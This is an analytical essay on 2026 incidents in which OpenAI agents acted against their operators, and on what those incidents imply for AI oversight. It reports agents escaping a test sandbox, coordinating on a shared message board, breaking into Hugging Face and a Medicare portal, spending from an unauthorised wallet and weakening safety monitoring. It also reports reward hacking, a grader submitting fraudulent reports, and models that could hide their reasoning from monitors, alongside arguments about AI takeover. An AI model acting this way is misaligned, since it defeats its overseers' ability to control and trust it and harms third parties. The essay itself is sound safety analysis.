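In most of the cases so far, people did the harm and AI made it easier. AI systems might also act against the wishes of the people who run them. The argument for gradual release matters most for this risk, because a bad enough failure might leave nobody able to correct it. Small failures of this kind happened throughout 2026, though most of the details come from OpenAI, whose agents were responsible.

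### What the agents did

The largest incident began in July, when OpenAI was using a set of hacking exercises to test how dangerous several of its models were without the safeguards that customers' versions have. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the 898 exercises included 198 that none of its models had ever solved. Agents stuck on hard exercises got out of their isolated test environment, searched the internet for answers and broke into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately, but they used a shared internal system as a message board and built on each other's discoveries. Of the exercises they discussed there, 93% were among the 198 unsolved ones.

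The agents gained nothing from the break-in. Most already had the answer they needed, but they had read online about a stricter marking scheme than the one OpenAI was using and kept going to satisfy it. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot".

According to Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026), OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by mid-October, the earliest from January and most from May or June. One agent downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had at first blocked it. Another model made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it. In both cases, the model's written reasoning included the question of whether the action was ethical, followed by grounds for going ahead. On 20 October OpenAI described two further cases, in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to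 weaken its safety monitoring.

In early September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported roughly 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki for software developers, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted the next day it had not disclosed the episode. Gizmodo reported that OpenAI then wrote it was "past time for us to define standards" on sharing such incidents.

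### How Australia found out

Emails that the Australian government released to parliament in November show when each step of one incident happened. On 19 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. The dates come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

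| Step | Date | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| Agent enters the portal | 19 June | 0 |
| OpenAI has recorded the incident internally | By 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails the agency that runs Medicare | 10 September | 83 |
| Agency staff notice the email | 11 September | 84 |
| Agency confirms the flaw | 15 September | 88 |
| Prime minister's office learns of it | Nine days after the email | 92 |

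For more than half of that time, apparently nobody knew about the breach, which OpenAI found only by going back over billions of past runs. OpenAI then had a record of it for another 29 days before emailing Australia. The email sat for a day and a half in an inbox that the agency checks once a day.

OpenAI found no sign that the agent had read patient records, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects minor. A law could shorten the second delay and a better inbox could shorten the third, regardless of how capable the agent was. The first delay is different because it depends on whether somebody can recognise the breach in the records.

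### How companies and governments responded

According to Mowshowitz, Sam Altman told the journalist Alex Heath that OpenAI had stopped training Astra, its next flagship model, for two weeks and had put a larger run on hold. In September the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, with more deception and more trouble staying within authorised tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November.

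The company now uses software to read the written reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship before Astra, during all training and testing that involves tools. If the software raises one of its most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

OpenAI also set up a disclosure framework and published its first six reports under it in mid-September, according to Forlini's *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (2026). The framework is voluntary, and Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed in the United States so far would not cover these events. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, list seven choices that designers of any reporting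 system have to make, including who reports, who receives the report, whether near misses count, who enforces the duty and what happens afterwards, and OpenAI has made all of them itself.

Outside evaluators gained much more access to the companies' work. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, would have access similar to its employees', and compared them to the examiners regulators place inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each of which works within an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

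In an early case of redaction, METR published an estimate on 5 November of how fast Anthropic's models were improving. Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. Readers could still see METR's conclusion, including its statement that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration, but they could not check METR's reasoning.

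The US government relied on a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September. (The administration uses "super intelligence" for all AI.) According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies may have to choose auditors before the standards for the audits are settled.

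Australia plans binding rules for frontier AI companies, with legislation due in 2027. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes a new regulator that could penalise companies for breaching safety duties, refusing independent checks of their models or failing to report cybersecurity incidents "rapidly". The rules would apply to every frontier company that wants to operate in the country, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Australia To Launch AI Safety Regulator After OpenAI's Breach of Government Portal* (2026). The government has also accepted a recommendation to consider making it a crime for a company that develops a harmful model to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Prins Ralson, who heads the Australian Computer Society, asked where the people qualified to test the models would come from.

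Anthropic delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei wrote that the company wanted time to improve security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

### Which measures need the system to be catchable

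Nearly all these responses depend on someone being able to tell when a system has misbehaved. The table shows how useful each would be against a system that could hide what it was doing.

| Measure | What it relies on | Against a system that hides well |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring written reasoning | Reasoning that reveals what the system is doing | Misses it, and raises no alarm |
| Testing before release | The system behaving in tests as it would in use | Passes a model it should fail |
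| Incident reports and duties to notify | Somebody noticing the incident | Reports dry up |
| Embedded evaluators | Access to staff, records and decisions | Still check the company, but may misjudge the system |
| Isolating test environments | Barriers that the system can't break | Depends on the barrier |
| Delaying training | The company's willingness to wait | Works for as long as the company waits |

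Since July, OpenAI has invested more heavily in monitoring agents' written reasoning than in any other measure, and the evidence on it is mixed. The company says that its present monitor, had it been running, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI improved its monitoring after the incident for precisely the kinds of behaviour involved, so the result is weaker evidence that the monitor would catch new kinds.

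Between July and the autumn, OpenAI extended this safeguard to far more of its work but also learned that it would work less well on its newest model, Astra. The company's own evaluations found a substantial decline in how much Astra's written reasoning can reveal about possible misbehaviour, Fortune reported. CSIS, a Washington think tank, warns in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* that future models may learn to omit or hide parts of their reasoning.

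The gap in July, however, was in coverage. OpenAI had monitors but had not run them on these tests. Checking whether a safeguard is switched on is just as useful with a stronger model.

### The argument that there is only one try

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has worked on AI risk since long before chatbots, think that experience with catchable systems is of little use for the danger that matters. Yudkowsky set out the argument in *AGI Ruin* (2022), and the two developed it in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). It runs roughly as follows:

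1. While an AI system is too weak to defeat the people overseeing it, they can survive its failures, study them and fix them.
2. If systems keep getting stronger, one will eventually be able to defeat its overseers if it tries.
3. If that system has goals its makers didn't intend, it may try, and afterwards nobody will be in a position to correct anything.
4. The methods for making it safe therefore have to work the first time anyone uses them on a system of that kind.

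Yudkowsky calls this getting alignment right on the "first critical try". He argues that engineers usually succeed by failing repeatedly, but that a critical failure here would leave them no second attempt. He doesn't claim that the problem is unsolvable in principle. The book compares the task to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground for years but can't reach to repair after launch.

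People need to know how AI systems behave when they can defeat oversight, but all the incidents they can study come from systems that could not, at least not for good. Even a large sample of these incidents may therefore be a poor guide. A system that would turn on its overseers if it could win has reason to behave well while it would lose, so a clean record can't distinguish it from a harmless one.

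Soares adds a reason to expect the two populations to differ. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022) he predicts that at some point a system's abilities will extend to many new areas at once, while the good behaviour it learned in training will not extend as far. His analogy is human evolution. Natural selection gave people appetites that for a long time led them to have descendants well enough, but people eventually became clever enough to invent contraception.

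Toner reaches a milder version of the conclusion. Her case for adaptation buffers covers only misuse, and she is "much less sanguine" about adapting to AI takeover because people have long experience of new technologies giving criminals stronger tools but none of machines more capable than themselves. OpenAI concedes that lessons from earlier models are "not definitive" for later ones, so the disagreement with it is over how much this weakens its case.

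The argument depends heavily on what "defeat" means in its second step. In 2026 agents did defeat oversight in a limited sense, getting past OpenAI's barriers for days. One entered and left an Australian portal 54 days before the company had a record of it. People still recovered, because the agents had escaped notice without gaining any power to stop OpenAI from switching them off. If future systems have many such partial successes before a complete one is possible, overseers will get evidence from closer and closer to the danger, but they won't get much if the gap between partial and complete success is short. The 2026 incidents show that partial successes happen, but not how long that gap is.

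### Do failures come in mild forms first?

The main reply to Yudkowsky and Soares is that milder misbehaviour appears before the dangerous system does, and people can learn from it. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes everyday examples, such as models that do sloppy work on hard tasks and oversell the result. The agents in July were doing something related called reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers didn't intend. OpenAI points out that researchers saw AI systems do this in simple video games a decade ago. OpenAI also recorded a rising rate of complex cheating during one of the training runs that produced the model most responsible for the break-in.

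Milder forms of the problem did come first, but people made poor use of them. In late May, an internal OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet. This information did not reach the leaders who handled an outage that the agents caused in early July. They treated the outage as an ordinary security problem, closed the known hole, rebuilt the affected system and resumed the tests. The fix addressed only one route in, and the same models had a new message board by 8 July and were inside Hugging Face's servers within days.

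*OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems*, an essay written angrily in an afternoon, counts at least three high-profile failures in how the company trained its models. The first was GPT-4o, a 2024 model for ChatGPT that learned to flatter users because OpenAI trained it on their thumbs-up ratings. In 2025 the company had to withdraw an update that made the flattery much worse. The essay is one-sided, but it identifies the weak point in the reply. Both the flattery and the July cheating came from rewarding a model for something easy to measure, and learning that lesson from the flattery did not prevent the cheating.

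OpenAI changed far more after July than it had after May. It locked away the main model, moved staff onto safety work and accepted costly delays. This fits what the epidemics suggest, that people learn little from small disasters until the disasters hurt them. Most of the 19 published cases date from before those changes, but this is weak evidence that the changes worked, because incidents from the autumn may not have come to light yet. OpenAI learned of three of the four cases it added in October only two or three months after they happened. A count of autumn cases published next spring would be much better evidence, given the monitoring now in place.

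A more basic difficulty is that the agents in these cases hardly hid what they were doing. They wrote down their plans and doubts, and posted openly on a board that OpenAI could read. People have therefore been practising on careless rule-breakers, not the careful ones that worry Yudkowsky and Soares. The most recent evidence on careful rule-breaking is the finding that Astra's reasoning reveals less.

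### Do evaluators and institutions learn something lasting?

Even if the lessons about each model go out of date, the people who study the models keep their skills and their access. In August METR and Redwood Research published their own investigation of the Hugging Face incident on the same day as OpenAI's. By mid-November METR had agreements with both companies. An evaluator who already has access and contacts at a company can start on the next model at once, much as South Korea's laboratories started on Covid-19 with an approval route they had used before.

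This is the strongest evidence in the 2026 record that adapting to weaker AI helps with stronger AI, and it concerns the companies more than the AI. Monitors weren't running, a warning wasn't passed upwards, and Australia wasn't told for a month. These were all human failures, and an outsider with access could catch the same kind of failure around a much stronger model. METR made this kind of check when it found that Anthropic had understated its acceleration.

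The practice is less useful for judging the models themselves. Evaluators, too, learn from systems they can catch misbehaving, which may not prepare them for misbehavior they can't detect. They also need the companies' consent unless a law requires companies to grant access, and the companies decide what to redact. If Australia passes its rules, it will be able to demand independent checks, but no such power existed during the incidents.

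### More than one barrier

A further reply is that safety need not depend on any single safeguard holding. If three barriers each stop 90% of an agent's attempts to do something forbidden, and they fail independently, 10 in every 10,000 attempts get past all three. If a single weakness also defeats all three at once in 1% of attempts, about 110 in 10,000 get through. How well several barriers work together therefore depends mostly on whether they share a weakness.

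The July incident provides evidence for using several layers of defence. When OpenAI reran the hacking exercises with the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT in normal use, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold. Some agents that came across the message board declined to take part, and a few took steps to stop others from transferring private data. Hugging Face, a separate company with its own defences, announced the intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected it to OpenAI's models.

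The 2026 incidents also provide evidence of shared weaknesses. Once one agent had found a way around a barrier, the others learned the method through the message board, so a barrier that might have stopped most of them separately stopped very few. OpenAI also uses AI models to grade other models' work. One of these graders was inconsistent about whether the hospital data download was a problem, and another tried to submit fraudulent reports in October. An overseer and an agent trained by the same company may well share a blind spot. Yudkowsky and Soares would add that a capable enough system is itself the shared weakness, since it can look for a way through every barrier at once.

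Layered defences make most failures less likely and give people time to notice them. They work well against agents like those of 2026, but they would fail against agents above some level of capability, and no one knows what that level is.

### How much time forecasters think is left

These disagreements matter more because there may be only a few years to settle them. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, though it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. It attributed perhaps 80% of the speed-up to AI itself. In response, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, revised their forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). All of them now think AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow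 down substantially. Before the update, even the forecaster who expected it soonest gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The group gives a 35–65% chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects other reactions. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. There are also many sceptics. Some caution about the new forecasts is reasonable because they rely heavily on an estimate for a single company, and Anthropic withheld the best evidence for that estimate. Lifland and colleagues also warn that they published quickly and may have made modelling errors, though they doubt that these would change the main conclusion.

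The delays that companies have adopted are small compared with such forecasts. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project estimates that Anthropic's delay of six weeks or more will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The effect is probably this small in large part because smaller-scale research continues during the delay.

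Amodei has also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using each new frontier model for their own research, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the effect of such waits. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37. The delays are longer than the waits, presumably because the rule applies to every new model, but they are limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly behind. Amodei had written that pacing could greatly reduce the risk if it gave an extra year or two, but by this estimate his 60-day rule would give about four months.

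Lifland thinks that even a year or two would be far too little. He argues that making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than the American lead over China, so it would need an international agreement. In July, more than a thousand employees of frontier companies had asked for something similar. Their statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), says governments and companies may need "the option to buy time" but do not have the tools to do it, and asks the US government to back an international effort to build them.

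Australia expects to introduce its rules in 2027, perhaps a year or more after the breach that prompted them. That is an ordinary timetable for legislation, but if METR is right that AI progress is now twice as fast as before, the first models covered by the rules would be about two years ahead, at the old pace, of the one that entered the Medicare portal.
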